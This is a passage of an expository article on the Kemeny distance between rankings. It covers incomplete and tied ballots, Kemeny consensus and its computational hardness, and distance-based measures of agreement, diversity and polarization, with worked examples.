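# The Kemeny distance between rankings and the problem of incomplete preferences

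## Rankings, missing comparisons and what a distance must do

The Kemeny distance, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, measures how much two rankings of the same options differ. It counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite order, plus one half for each pair that only one of them ties. Researchers use it to compare voters, to find a compromise ranking for a group, and to measure how divided the group is. The definition works only if both people have placed every option, and often they have not. Voters stop after a few names, and survey designers show each respondent only part of the list. Several rival definitions extend the distance to incomplete rankings, and they differ largely because their inventors interpret a blank differently.

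### Kinds of ranking

Suppose there are four options, A, B, C and D. A voter who puts B first, then D, then A, then C has given a complete ranking, because every option has a place in it. The ranking is also strict, because no two options share a place. Another voter might put B first, A and D tied behind it, and C last. That ranking is still complete, but it is weak, meaning that ties are allowed. The tie means that this voter has considered A and D and judged them equally good.

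An incomplete ranking leaves some comparisons unstated, which can happen in more than one way. Suppose a voter choosing among five candidates, A to E, lists B, then D, and stops. This truncated ballot is usually taken to mean that B and D both beat the three unlisted candidates, so the only missing comparisons are those among A, C and E. Now suppose a researcher asks someone to rank only A, C and D from the same five, and she answers C, A, D. B and E are missing from this answer too, but she had no chance to place them, so we cannot infer that she likes them less than D.

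A ranking can contain both ties and blanks. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, write a ranking as a list of positions, with a dot for a blank. In (1, 2, 2, •, 4), the first option leads, the second and third tie behind it, and the fifth comes last of those ranked. The fourth has no position, so it is neither tied with any other option nor above or below one.

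The most general notion is the partial order, a consistent set of pairwise preferences in which some pairs may be left uncompared. Consistent means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Truncated ballots and rankings of an assigned subset are both partial orders, but some partial orders can't be written as a single list. For example, someone asked only "A or B?" and "C or D?" might prefer A to B and C to D, which leaves every other pair uncompared.

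Missing comparisons cannot always be treated as ties. For a truncated ballot, doing so at least yields a legitimate weak ranking, with all the unlisted options level at the bottom. It fails when a person ranks only an assigned subset. Suppose someone ranked A above C and never saw B. If the missing comparisons count as ties, A is level with B and B is level with C. Ties in a weak ranking are transitive, so A and C must also be level, which contradicts the person's ranking of A above C.

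### What a distance is for

The simplest use of a distance is to compare two people's preferences. A recommender system, for instance, finds the users whose tastes are closest to a customer's and suggests what they liked.

A second use is finding a consensus. Given the votes a₁, …, a_K, the task is to find the ranking r that makes the total

d(r, a₁) + d(r, a₂) + … + d(r, a_K)

as small as possible. Yoo and colleagues give corporate project selection, research funding and the ranking of academic programs as common cases. They allow the votes to be incomplete but require r to place every option, because in such settings there is typically a budget to share out according to the result.

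Distances also help to describe how far a group's members agree, how varied their opinions are, and whether they fall into camps. In *Clustering Orders*, Kamishima (2003) sorted 1,025 people into two clusters by how they ranked types of sushi. The larger cluster, of 628 people, leaned towards richer and more expensive kinds. He measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses differences in position, rather than with the Kemeny distance, but clustering with either follows the same steps. Each cluster has a central ranking, and each person is assigned to the cluster whose central ranking is nearest.

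For "nearest" to behave as it does on a map, the distance should be a metric, which means that for any rankings a, b and c:

- d(a, b) = d(b, a). The distance is the same in both directions.
- d(a, b) = 0 exactly when a = b. Only identical rankings are at distance zero.
- d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b.

Together these conditions rule out negative distances, since 0 = d(a, a) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, a) = 2d(a, b). The third condition, the triangle inequality, matters most in practice. If two voters each lie within 4 of a proposed compromise, they must lie within 8 of each other. Without the triangle inequality, both could be close to the compromise but any distance apart, so a cluster around a central ranking might contain voters with almost nothing in common.

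Some authors allow the distance between things that are not identical to be zero. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, use what they call a pseudodistance because they compare whole elections, and two elections with the same structure but different candidates should count as alike. The choice is less clear for individual ballots. Suppose a ballot over five candidates lists A, B, C and stops, while a weak ranking places A, B, C and then ties D with E at the bottom. Whether the distance between them should be zero depends on whether they express the same opinion, and that depends on what the voter meant by stopping.

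### How often comparisons are missing

Irish voters elect their parliament by numbering the candidates in order of preference, and they may rank as many or as few as they wish, according to the website RCV123. At the 2002 general election, three constituencies (Dublin North, Dublin West and Meath) used electronic voting for the first time at an Irish election, Weeks (2003) reports in *The Irish Parliamentary Election, 2003*. That is presumably why researchers have full ballot records from those three. The records are in *Irish Election Data (00001)* (2013), part of PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They hold 43,942 ballots over 12 candidates for Dublin North, 29,988 over 9 for Dublin West and 64,081 over 14 for Meath. Faliszewski and colleagues report that most of these voters ranked only some top candidates. A Meath voter who lists three names leaves 55 of the 91 pairs of candidates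 without an order.

The gaps in the best-known sushi survey are far larger and have a different cause. Its 5,000 respondents gave complete rankings of the same ten popular types of sushi. In a further exercise, they each ranked ten types out of 100. According to *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), these ten were chosen at random for each person, with types that appear on more restaurant menus more likely to be chosen. Ten types make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so each respondent ordered one pair in 110. If the draw had been uniform, two respondents would have had one type in common on average. The menu weighting raises that average somewhat.

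Kamishima (2005), in *Nantonac Collaborative Filtering*, says people can sort about ten objects at a time, far fewer than 100. Yoo and colleagues write that when a committee has many objects to rank, the realistic approach is to give each judge a smaller subset, because judges forced to rank everything make arbitrary or careless choices.

The sushi data also show how easily one kind of incompleteness can be mistaken for another. PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014) summarizes the second file as strict orderings of 100 kinds of sushi and doesn't mention that each respondent's ten types were drawn at random. Faliszewski and colleagues cite the file as an example of truncation and mistakenly describe it as people's top ten out of 100. A respondent's tenth place may be the type she likes least of all 100, and her favorite may not have been among the ten she ranked. Placing the other 90 types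 below her ten adds 900 preferences she never expressed.

In sport the gaps come from accidents. Faliszewski and colleagues treat a Formula 1 season as an election in which each race is a vote that ranks the drivers in the order they finished. A season has around 20 races and 20 drivers, and not every driver completes every race. A breakdown can remove any driver, including the fastest, whereas an Irish ballot leaves out only the candidates at the bottom. To simulate race data, Faliszewski and colleagues therefore drop each candidate from each vote independently with a fixed probability. For political ballots they go down each vote from the top and stop at a random point, a pattern they compare to the vote for the leadership of the British Labour Party. Random dropping distorts the election much more than cutting votes short. If half the voters exactly reverse the other half, only two candidates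 ever come first, but after random dropping any candidate may come first in a vote.

### What a missing comparison can mean

The most common convention in elections is to treat unlisted options as tied below every listed one. This tied-last reading fits a voter who has considered every candidate, ranked the ones she could live with and regards the rest as equally bad. It also fits a race if the question is who collected results, since a driver who retires has collected none. Zhang (2026), in *Ranking with Confidence*, objects that the convention turns neutrality or lack of knowledge into disapproval. He also argues that where candidates earn points by position, it penalizes the unlisted ones and so encourages voters to leave rivals off on purpose. The objection has force against tied-last as a default. It doesn't apply to a voter who really does reject everyone she left out, but her ballot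 looks exactly like that of someone who had never heard of the others.

On the unknown-preference reading, the voter has a full ranking, but part of it was not observed. This reading suits ballots with room for only five names and studies where a researcher chose the questions. It also suits the Formula 1 data if the aim is to learn how fast the drivers are, because a car that broke down would have finished somewhere if it had kept running. Analysts then work with completions, the complete strict rankings that contradict nothing the voter stated. A person who ranked A above C and never saw B has three completions: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* uses this idea in a probability model, where the chance of the answer "A above C" is the sum of the chances of those three rankings in the population. The model assumes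 that how people order A and C does not depend on which other options they were shown.

Yoo and colleagues defend a neutral reading, on which leaving an option unlisted implies nothing about how the voter compares it with the listed options or with other unlisted ones. Unlike the unknown-preference reading, it does not assume that the voter has a hidden ranking. A sushi respondent who has never eaten sea urchin may have no view on it. The neutral reading is most convincing when someone other than the voter chose the options to be ranked, as in the sushi survey, where the items were drawn based on restaurant menus rather than the respondent's taste. It is weakest for Irish ballots, where voters choose whom to list by preference, so an analyst who ignores that choice discards information.

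Faliszewski and colleagues use two of these readings in a single paper. One of their measures assumes that the voter sees the unlisted candidates as equally bad. The other assumes that she could rank them but did not report the ranking, and gives every completion the same probability.

A fourth possibility is that the voter has considered both options and finds them incomparable. Someone choosing between a well-paid job and an interesting one may judge neither better without considering them equal. If the jobs were exactly tied, a slightly higher salary for one would settle the choice, but often it does not. Incomparability is plausible where people judge by several standards at once, such as a panel that scores projects on cost and quality and declares a winner only when both scores favour the same project. Yoo and colleagues discuss an older line of work that treats "incomparable" as a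 relation in its own right, alongside preferred, dispreferred and indifferent. They distinguish it from their own approach because the older work builds in assumptions about options that a judge never evaluated.

### Two ballots

For example, with five candidates, A to E, one voter lists A, B, C in that order and another lists A, E. Suppose first that these are truncated ballots, so each voter prefers every listed candidate to every unlisted one. The five candidates form ten pairs.

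| Pairs | Voter listing A, B, C | Voter listing A, E |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E | prefers A | prefers A |
| B–E, C–E | prefers B and C to E | prefers E to B and C |
| B–C, B–D, C–D | prefers B to C, and both to D | no order given |
| D–E | no order given | prefers E to D |

The two voters agree on four pairs and disagree on two. For each of the remaining four pairs, exactly one voter has given an order.

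On the tied-last reading, the table has no blanks. The voter who listed A, B, C ranks D and E equal, and the voter who listed A, E ranks B, C and D equal. On the unknown-preference reading, the blanks stand for orders that exist but that nobody recorded. The longer ballot then has two possible completions and the shorter has six.

Now suppose the same marks come from a survey in which one person saw only A, B and C and the other saw only A and E. The number of completions rises to 20 for the first person and 60 for the second, because the options each person never saw could sit anywhere in the order. On the neutral reading, A is the only option both people ranked, so they have no ranked pair in common and no longer disagree about E.

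## The Kemeny distance on complete rankings

When both rankings place every option, three common ways of computing the Kemeny distance always give the same number. The most direct is to count the pairs of options on which the rankings disagree. For example, ABCD, the strict ranking with A first and D last, disagrees with BADC on two of the six pairs, {A, B} and {C, D}, so the distance between them is 2.

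The second way counts the fewest adjacent swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other. Swapping A and B turns ABCD into BACD, and swapping C and D then gives BADC. One swap would not be enough, because each swap changes the order of only one pair. The number of swaps needed never exceeds the number of reversed pairs, because as long as a ranking differs from its target, some two neighbours are in the wrong order, and swapping them corrects that pair. This version of the distance is much older than Kemeny's work. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace it to Cramer in 1750 and list several of its names, including swap distance, bubble-sort distance and inversion metric.

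The third way turns each ranking into a matrix of signs. The entry in row A and column B is 1 if A is above B, −1 if A is below B, and 0 if they tie or are the same option.

| Row | Signs against A, B, C, D in ABCD | Signs against A, B, C, D in BADC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, −1, 1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| C | −1, −1, 0, 1 | −1, −1, 0, −1 |
| D | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 0 |

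The distance between rankings x and y is a quarter of the sum of the absolute differences:

d(x, y) = ¼ Σ |xᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ|

The two matrices differ in four entries, by 2 each time. The sum is 8, and a quarter of it is 2.

All three methods also work for rankings with ties. For example, the weak ranking A(BC) puts A first and ties B with C behind it. It agrees with ABC about A, but only A(BC) ties B and C, so the pair count gives a distance of 1/2. The matrices differ by 1 in two entries, and a quarter of 2 is again 1/2. Moving from ABC to A(BC) also counts as half a swap, since B and C become tied without changing places. More generally, merging a group of p tied options with a neighbouring group of q creates pq new ties and counts as pq/2 swaps, and splitting them again counts as the same number. The distance between two weak rankings is the smallest total number of swaps in any series of merges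 and splits that leads from one to the other.

A fourth form represents each ranking as a set of ordered pairs, with (x, y) in the set when x stands at least as high as y. A tie therefore puts both (x, y) and (y, x) in the set. The symmetric difference of two sets consists of the elements that belong to exactly one of them. Mirkin and Fenner (2019), in *Distance and consensus for preference relations corresponding to ordered partitions*, showed that the size of this difference equals the Kemeny distance, up to a scale factor. If a reversal counts as 1, the distance is half that size. ABCD and BADC differ in (A, B), (B, A), (C, D) and (D, C), so their distance is 2, while ABC and A(BC) differ only in (C, B), so their distance is 1/2.

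This form makes the triangle inequality easy to see. If an ordered pair belongs to ranking a but not to c, a third ranking b differs from c if it has the pair and from a if it lacks it. Every difference between a and c therefore counts toward either the distance from a to b or the distance from b to c, so the sum of those two distances is at least the distance from a to c. The sum is larger only if b has a pair that a and c both lack, or lacks a pair that both have.

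### Two scales and a correlation coefficient

Published formulas use two scales, and *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) presents both. The Kendall tau distance applies to strict rankings and counts 1 for each reversed pair. The Kemeny–Snell distance counts 2 for a reversal and 1 for a pair that only one ranking ties, so on strict rankings it is twice the Kendall tau distance. The larger scale arises because Kemeny set the smallest positive distance at 1, and when rankings may contain ties, the smallest possible change is to make or break a single tie. In this reference a reversal counts 1, so the smallest change is 1/2, and distances on Kemeny's original scale have to be halved.

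Some methods for combining rankings with ties use neither scale. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, point out that two well-known papers on the problem count a pair tied in only one ranking as much as a reversed pair. This gives a different distance, under which moving from ABC to ACB is a distance of 1 directly but 2 by way of A(BC).

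Kendall's tau is a correlation coefficient built from the same pairs. For strict rankings it equals the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. With m options and Kemeny distance d,

τ = 1 − 4d / (m(m − 1))

It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exact opposites, and for ABCD and BADC it is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3.

When rankings contain ties, the formula above no longer holds for Kendall's coefficient. Kendall's general formula multiplies the matching entries of the two sign matrices, adds up the products and divides by a factor that shrinks as the rankings contain more ties (Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano, *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, 2014). A ranking that ties everything has a matrix of zeros, so its correlation with itself is 0/0, which is undefined. In 2002 Emond and Mason proposed a coefficient,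 tau-x, that gives a tied pair the score 1 in both directions and always divides by m(m − 1). The two products for a pair then add up to 2 if the rankings agree on it, including when both tie it, to 0 if only one of them ties it, and to −2 if they reverse it. This sum is 2 minus four times the pair's contribution to the Kemeny distance, so the formula above holds exactly for tau-x, with or without ties. For ABC and A(BC) it gives 1 − 2/6 = 2/3. Finding the ranking with the highest average tau-x therefore also finds the one with the lowest average Kemeny distance. Yoo and colleagues later extended tau-x to incomplete rankings.

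### The conditions that lead to the formula

Many other ways of comparing rankings are possible, so why choose this one? Kemeny's answer in 1959 was a list of conditions that a reasonable distance should meet, together with the claim that only one distance meets them all. He and Snell published the proof in a book in 1962. In plain words, the conditions are:

- *Metric.* The distance meets the three requirements for a metric given in the previous section.
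- *Betweenness.* If b lies between a and c, then d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c).
- *Neutrality.* Renaming the options in both rankings at once changes nothing.
- *Reduction.* If two rankings have the same options in the same order at the top or at the bottom, deleting those options leaves the distance unchanged.
- *Unit of measurement.* The smallest positive distance is 1.

Amodio and colleagues list four conditions instead of five because they combine betweenness with the triangle inequality. In the set form, ranking b lies between a and c if it contains every ordered pair that a and c share and no pair that both lack. BAC lies between ABC and CBA because those two disagree on every pair, so any ranking lies between them. A(BC) lies between ABC and ACB because it keeps A on top, as both do, and ties B and C, the only pair on which they differ.

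Can and Storcken's proof shows how the conditions produce the formula. By neutrality, exchanging first and second place always costs the same amount, whichever options hold those places. Call it c₁, and call the cost of exchanging second and third place c₂. Now go from ABC to CBA in two ways:

- ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, which costs c₁ + c₂ + c₁
- ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, which costs c₂ + c₁ + c₂

Each intermediate ranking on either route lies between the previous ranking and CBA, so betweenness makes both sums equal to d(ABC, CBA), and c₁ = c₂. By the same argument further down a longer ranking, any two rankings that differ by one adjacent swap are the same distance apart. Since a shortest series of these swaps joins any two strict rankings, the distance between them must be a constant times the number of reversed pairs.

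The ranking A(BC), in which B and C are tied, lies between ABC and ACB. Exchanging the names B and C turns ABC into ACB but leaves A(BC) unchanged, so by neutrality A(BC) is equally far from both. It is therefore their midpoint, half a swap from each. Can and Storcken extend this to any weak ranking by breaking all its ties in one direction and then in the other, which places it midway between two strict rankings whose distances they already know. The unit of measurement then fixes the constant.

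The proof never uses reduction, although Kemeny and Snell relied on it in almost all of their intermediate steps. Reduction ensures that a swap at the bottom of a long ranking counts as much as a swap between two options on their own. But betweenness and neutrality already make all swaps within a ranking count equally, and the unit condition applies separately to every set of options, so the scale is the same for short and long rankings. Reduction therefore follows from the other four conditions. Can and Storcken show that none of those four is redundant by giving, for each, an example that fails only that condition. A distance that is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for all others fails only betweenness, and one that counts disagreements about one favoured option double fails only neutrality.

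Betweenness is the condition most open to dispute, because someone might reasonably think that a disagreement about first place matters more than one about last place. If c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, for example, the two routes from ABC to CBA have lengths 5 and 4, so they can't both equal the distance. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list therefore can't satisfy betweenness. The theorem shows only that anyone who accepts betweenness and neutrality must give swaps at the top and bottom equal weight, not that a top-weighted measure is wrong.

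### The Kemeny ranking

A Kemeny ranking is one with the smallest total distance to all the votes. Its cost can be worked out pair by pair. Suppose p voters put u above v, q voters put v above u, and t voters tie them. Kawashima and Sukegawa give the cost of each possible verdict, which on the present scale is:

| Verdict on the pair | Contribution to the total distance |
|---|---|
| u above v | q + t/2 |
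| u and v tied | (p + q)/2 |
| v above u | p + t/2 |

Finding a Kemeny ranking is not trivial, because choosing the order that adds least to the total distance for each pair may produce contradictions. With three votes ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority of two to one prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Any strict ranking must override at least one of these majorities. For strict votes, Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses a standard rewriting of the total distance as a fixed amount that depends only on the votes, plus the margin of every majority that the ranking overrides. Here the fixed amount is 3 and each margin is 1, so ABC, BCA and CAB each reach the minimum of 4, which shows that a Kemeny ranking need not be unique.

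The same rewriting explains the best-known property of the method, that a Kemeny ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. If a ranking places it anywhere but first, moving it to the top stops overriding some majorities and affects no other pair. A stronger result also covers elections without such a winner. If a majority prefers u to v, and no chain of majority wins leads back from v to u, every Kemeny ranking puts u above v. Kawashima and Sukegawa extended this result to rankings with ties. In their version, a pair is linked in both directions when a tie adds no more to the total distance than the better of the two strict orders, unless all three verdicts add the same amount.

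Two further arguments support the Kemeny ranking. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, cite Young and Levenglick's theorem that no other voting rule combines neutrality and the Condorcet property with consistency. Consistency means that if two groups of voters arrive at the same ranking, the combined group arrives at it too. The other argument is statistical and uses the Mallows model, in which there is one correct ranking r₀ and each voter reports a ranking r with probability proportional to e^(−θ·d(r, r₀)) for some positive θ, so rankings farther from r₀ are less likely. The probability of all the votes together depends on r₀ only through their total distance from it, and is highest when r₀ is the Kemeny ranking. This argument presumes that a correct ranking exists, which is a more natural assumption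 for judges of gymnastics than for voters with different interests.

However, Mirkin and Fenner applied the method to Likert scales, on which survey respondents choose among a few ordered answers, and found the Kemeny consensus rather insensitive to the data. They recommend using more sensitive methods alongside it.

### Computing it

With ten options there are 3,628,800 strict rankings and, according to Romano and colleagues, 102,247,563 rankings if ties are allowed. Checking each one soon becomes impossible as options are added. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP, which is probably false. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the problem stays hard for any fixed even number of voters from four upwards. With two voters it is easy, since either vote is itself a Kemeny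 ranking. By 2019 other researchers had proved it hard for every odd number from seven up, which left three and five unresolved.

Peters closed the gap in July 2026 by proving that the problem is hard for three voters. The proof also covers five, because adding two exactly opposite votes changes no majority margin. It translates another hard problem, MAX CUT, into an election. The task in MAX CUT is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. For each point, Peters creates six blocks of candidates whose majorities allow exactly two orders with the smallest total distance, one for each side. Each link adds two more candidates, which add less to the total distance when the link's ends are on opposite sides. An algorithm that found the Kemeny ranking would therefore also find the best division. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra discovered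 the translation, first a complicated one for five voters after almost seven hours and later one for three. Peters simplified it with the help of AI models, which also verified it in the proof checker Lean.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, reached the same result independently and showed how the problem's difficulty depends on the level of agreement among voters. If, for every pair, more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order, the majorities cannot form a cycle, because any one voter can agree with at most two steps of a three-step cycle. The majority order is then the only Kemeny ranking and can be found quickly. If the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less, finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. Madarasi also showed that even checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking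 is hard with three voters.

This hardness applies to the worst cases, and many real problems are manageable. Romano and colleagues use a 0–1 variable for each ordered pair of options to record whether the first ranks at least as high as the second. Their program first solves the problem without requiring transitivity, then adds the transitivity constraints that the solution violates and solves again, repeating until none is violated. It solved 3,600 simulated problems with strict rankings of 10 to 50 options in at most 26 seconds each. With ties, a set of 170 options took 71 seconds and one of 351 took 37 minutes.

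Their faster method, BOLT, starts from several promising rankings, moves one option at a time, and regroups neighbours into ties where that lowers the total distance. It found the optimum in 72 of 83 problems where the exact program could confirm it, and came very close in the rest. Disagreement makes the search harder. In simulations with ties, BOLT found the exact optimum in 99% of cases with 50 options and fairly similar votes, but in only 7% of cases with 100 options and nearly random votes. Even its worst result in these simulations had an average tau-x less than 0.001 below the optimum. When voters disagree that much, many rankings are almost equally good, so missing the exact optimum matters little.

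For strict rankings, some methods also guarantee a total distance within a fixed factor of the minimum. The Copeland method ranks options by their number of head-to-head wins, and its total distance is never more than four times the minimum. Phung and Hamel generalized it to cases where an expert has fixed the order of some pairs in advance, and proved that the factor of four still holds. The ranking that is best by Spearman's footrule, which adds up differences in position, has a total distance of at most twice the minimum, but it may not put a Condorcet winner first.

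### Ties as a halfway point

In the Kemeny distance, a tie between B and C is 1/2 away from each of "B above C" and "C above B". The ranking that ties all m options is m(m − 1)/4 from every strict ranking, which is half the greatest possible distance, and its tau-x with each strict ranking is 0.

A Kemeny ranking can also contain ties. The table above shows that tying two options adds the least to the total distance when the voters who tie them outnumber the majority margin between them. Suppose two voters prefer B to C, one prefers C to B, and two tie them. Putting B first adds 2 to the total, tying them adds 1.5, and putting C first adds 3. Kawashima and Sukegawa proved a version of this for whole groups of options, including a condition under which two options must be tied in every Kemeny ranking. Romano and colleagues show that if no vote contains a tie, some Kemeny ranking is strict,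 because replacing a tied group with an ordering or with its reverse changes the total by opposite amounts, so one of the two is at least as good as the tie.

A voter who hasn't compared B and C has not declared them tied. Emond and Mason, whom Romano and colleagues quote, described a tie as a "positive statement of agreement". It is still tempting to record a missing comparison as a tie, because a tie lies halfway between the two strict orders. If either order is equally likely, the voter's expected distance on that pair from someone who prefers B to C is 1/2, the same as for a tie.

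Whether unlisted pairs are counted as ties or ignored can change the outcome. Suppose 100 people each list a few favourites, 20 of them place B above C, 10 place C above B, and 70 list neither. If the 70 blanks count as ties, the total distance for this pair alone is 15 when the result ties B and C and 45 when it puts B first, so the result is a tie. If the blanks are ignored, the distance is 15 for a tie and 10 for B first, so B comes out ahead. Romano and colleagues show that the choice matters only when the result may contain ties. If the Kemeny ranking has to be strict, counting the blanks as ties adds 35 to the distance for either order, so both treatments give the same answer.

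## Measuring agreement, diversity and polarization with the distance

Two groups can have the same Kemeny ranking even though one is nearly unanimous and the other is deeply split. To tell them apart, we need to know how far the votes are from that ranking. Suppose n voters each rank all m candidates without ties, and let M be the number of pairs of candidates, m(m − 1)/2.

### The agreement index

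The simplest measure takes one pair of candidates at a time. If 60% of the voters prefer x to y and 40% prefer y to x, the gap between the two shares is 0.2. The agreement index A(E) of an election E is the average of these gaps over all M pairs. It is 1 when everyone casts the same vote and 0 when the voters split equally on every pair.

Suppose five people vote ABC, ABC, ACB, BAC and CBA. Three prefer A to B, four prefer A to C, and three prefer B to C. The gaps are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the index is 1/3.

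The index has an exact link to the Kemeny distance. The majority relation records, for each pair, the order that more voters prefer, or a tie if the numbers are equal. If the gap on a pair is g, a share (1 − g)/2 of the voters disagree with the majority, and each of them adds 1 to the total distance between the votes and the majority relation. If the numbers are equal, every voter adds 1/2, and since g is then 0, the pair again contributes n(1 − g)/2. Adding up all the pairs gives

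total distance from the votes to the majority relation = n · M · (1 − A(E)) / 2

In the example this is 5 · 3 · (2/3) / 2 = 5. The majority relation is the ranking ABC, and the five votes are at distances 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 from it, which sum to 5.

When the majorities form no cycle, this total is also the total distance of a Kemeny ranking, so the agreement index and the Kemeny total can each be calculated from the other. When there is a cycle, the index no longer determines the Kemeny total. The cyclic votes ABC, BCA and CAB from the previous section also have an agreement index of 1/3. Their total distance to the majority relation is 3, but their total distance to a Kemeny ranking is 4.

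### Three names for one measure

Economists and computer scientists have studied this index, or its complement 1 − A(E), under three names. *Measuring the cohesiveness of preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2013) treats it as cohesiveness, the similarity of preferences within a group. The paper's axioms lead to a family of measures with one parameter, which sets how much cohesiveness changes when one person reverses a pair, given how many others rank the pair each way. In the agreement index, each person who switches to the larger side of a pair raises the index by 2/(nM), regardless of the sizes of the two sides.

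In *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, Hashemi and Endriss (2014) treat the same quantity as one possible measure of diversity. They also consider counting the different rankings that occur and adding up the distances between all pairs of voters. Their third approach adds up the distances from the votes to a compromise. If the compromise is the majority relation, this sum equals (1 − A(E)) · nM/2.

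Which of these one prefers depends on what diversity is supposed to mean. One condition they discuss is that diversity should never rise when a voter replaces her ranking with another voter's. This is more restrictive than it sounds. Suppose nine people vote ABC and one votes CBA. Four of the nine could switch to CBA one after another, making the groups equal, and then four could switch back. Since diversity may not rise at any step, a split of nine to one must count as exactly as diverse as a split of five to five. The number of different rankings meets this condition. The complement of the agreement index does not, because it rises from 0.2 to 1 as the split becomes equal.

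The third name is polarization. Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015), in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, argue that polarization is the sum of the antagonisms over pairs of alternatives, and prove that their measure is the only one that meets a set of conditions. Their *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (2017) explains the intuition. With only two alternatives, a society is most polarized when half of it prefers one and half prefers the other, and least polarized when everyone agrees. Measuring polarization this way for each pair and averaging gives 1 − A(E). (Their 2017 formula gives half this value, but a factor of 2 must be missing, since their own conditions require a society split into equal halves with opposite preferences to score 1.) The 2017 paper also allows some pairs to count for more than others.

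Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, object that 1 − A(E) measures only disagreement, not diversity or polarization. They compare three extreme elections: identity, where all votes are the same; antagonism, where half the voters cast one ranking and the other half its reverse; and uniformity, where every possible ranking occurs equally often. The agreement index A(E) is 1 for identity and 0 for the other two, because both split the voters equally on every pair of candidates. It therefore cannot distinguish an electorate of two opposed camps from one with no camps.

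The sum of the distances between all pairs of voters also depends only on the head-to-head counts, because if p voters prefer x to y and q prefer y to x, then p · q pairs of voters disagree about x and y. The sum therefore can't distinguish antagonism from uniformity: with three candidates and six voters, it is 27 for both.

Two of the 2017 axioms, regularity and additivity, make the two elections equally polarized. Regularity gives a polarization of 0 to a unanimous group and 1 to two equal groups with opposite rankings. Under additivity, if the majorities of two groups never conflict, the polarization of the combined group is the average of their polarizations, weighted by size. The six possible rankings of three candidates can be split into three couples: ABC with CBA, ACB with BCA, and BAC with CAB. Each couple has polarization 1 by regularity. No couple has a majority on any pair of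 candidates, so additivity applies, and the uniformity election also has polarization 1.

Anyone who finds uniformity less polarized than antagonism must therefore reject additivity. I think rejecting it is right if polarization means the existence of camps, because combining different pairs of opposite rankings makes the camps less distinct. But additivity is sensible if each pair of candidates is a separate question and we only want to know how evenly people divide on it. Can and colleagues' definition of polarization, the extent to which opinions are opposed, fits this second aim.

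Karpov (2016), in *Preference diversity orderings*, criticizes the same measures on related grounds, arguing that head-to-head counts carry too little information to distinguish elections well. Using twelve axioms, he sorted the ten essentially different elections with three voters and three candidates into seven levels, from least to most diverse. None of the earlier indices reproduces this order. More recently, *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (2025) describes the literature on measuring polarization and diversity as "still not at all conclusive".

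### Allowing more than one compromise

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Faliszewski and colleagues ask how much closer the votes get to a compromise if the group may have several. The k-Kemeny distance is

κₖ(E) = the minimum, over all choices of k strict rankings r₁, …, rₖ, of Σ min(d(v, r₁), …, d(v, rₖ))

where the sum runs over all votes v. Each voter goes to the nearest of the k rankings, which serve as the centres of k groups. For k = 1 this is the total distance of a Kemeny ranking.

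A polarized group gains a great deal from a second centre, since each camp can have its own. The polarization index is

P(E) = 2 · (κ₁(E) − κ₂(E)) / (n · M)

The factor 2 makes the largest possible value 1. A vote's distances to any ranking and to its reverse add up to M, so the total distance from all n votes to at least one of the two is at most nM/2. κ₁ therefore can't be larger than nM/2.

In a diverse group, by contrast, many votes remain far from a centre even when there are several centres. The diversity index therefore adds up all the k-Kemeny distances, with smaller weights for larger k:

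D(E) = (κ₁(E)/1 + κ₂(E)/2 + … + κₙ(E)/n) / (n · M)

With three candidates, both indices can be worked out by hand. The six rankings form a ring, ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC and back to ABC, in which neighbours differ by one swap. In a uniformity election with six voters, the votes lie 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps from any one ranking, so κ₁ = 9. Two centres on opposite sides of the ring, such as ABC and CBA, leave the other four votes one step away each, so κ₂ = 4. Every further centre then takes over one vote and saves one step, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. The diversity index is

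(9 + 4/2 + 3/3 + 2/4 + 1/5 + 0) / 18 = 12.7/18 ≈ 0.71

and the polarization index is 2 · (9 − 4)/18 ≈ 0.56.

The table compares this with other six-voter elections, including one with three camps of two voters each.

| Election | Agreement | κ₁ to κ₆ | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antagonism | 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
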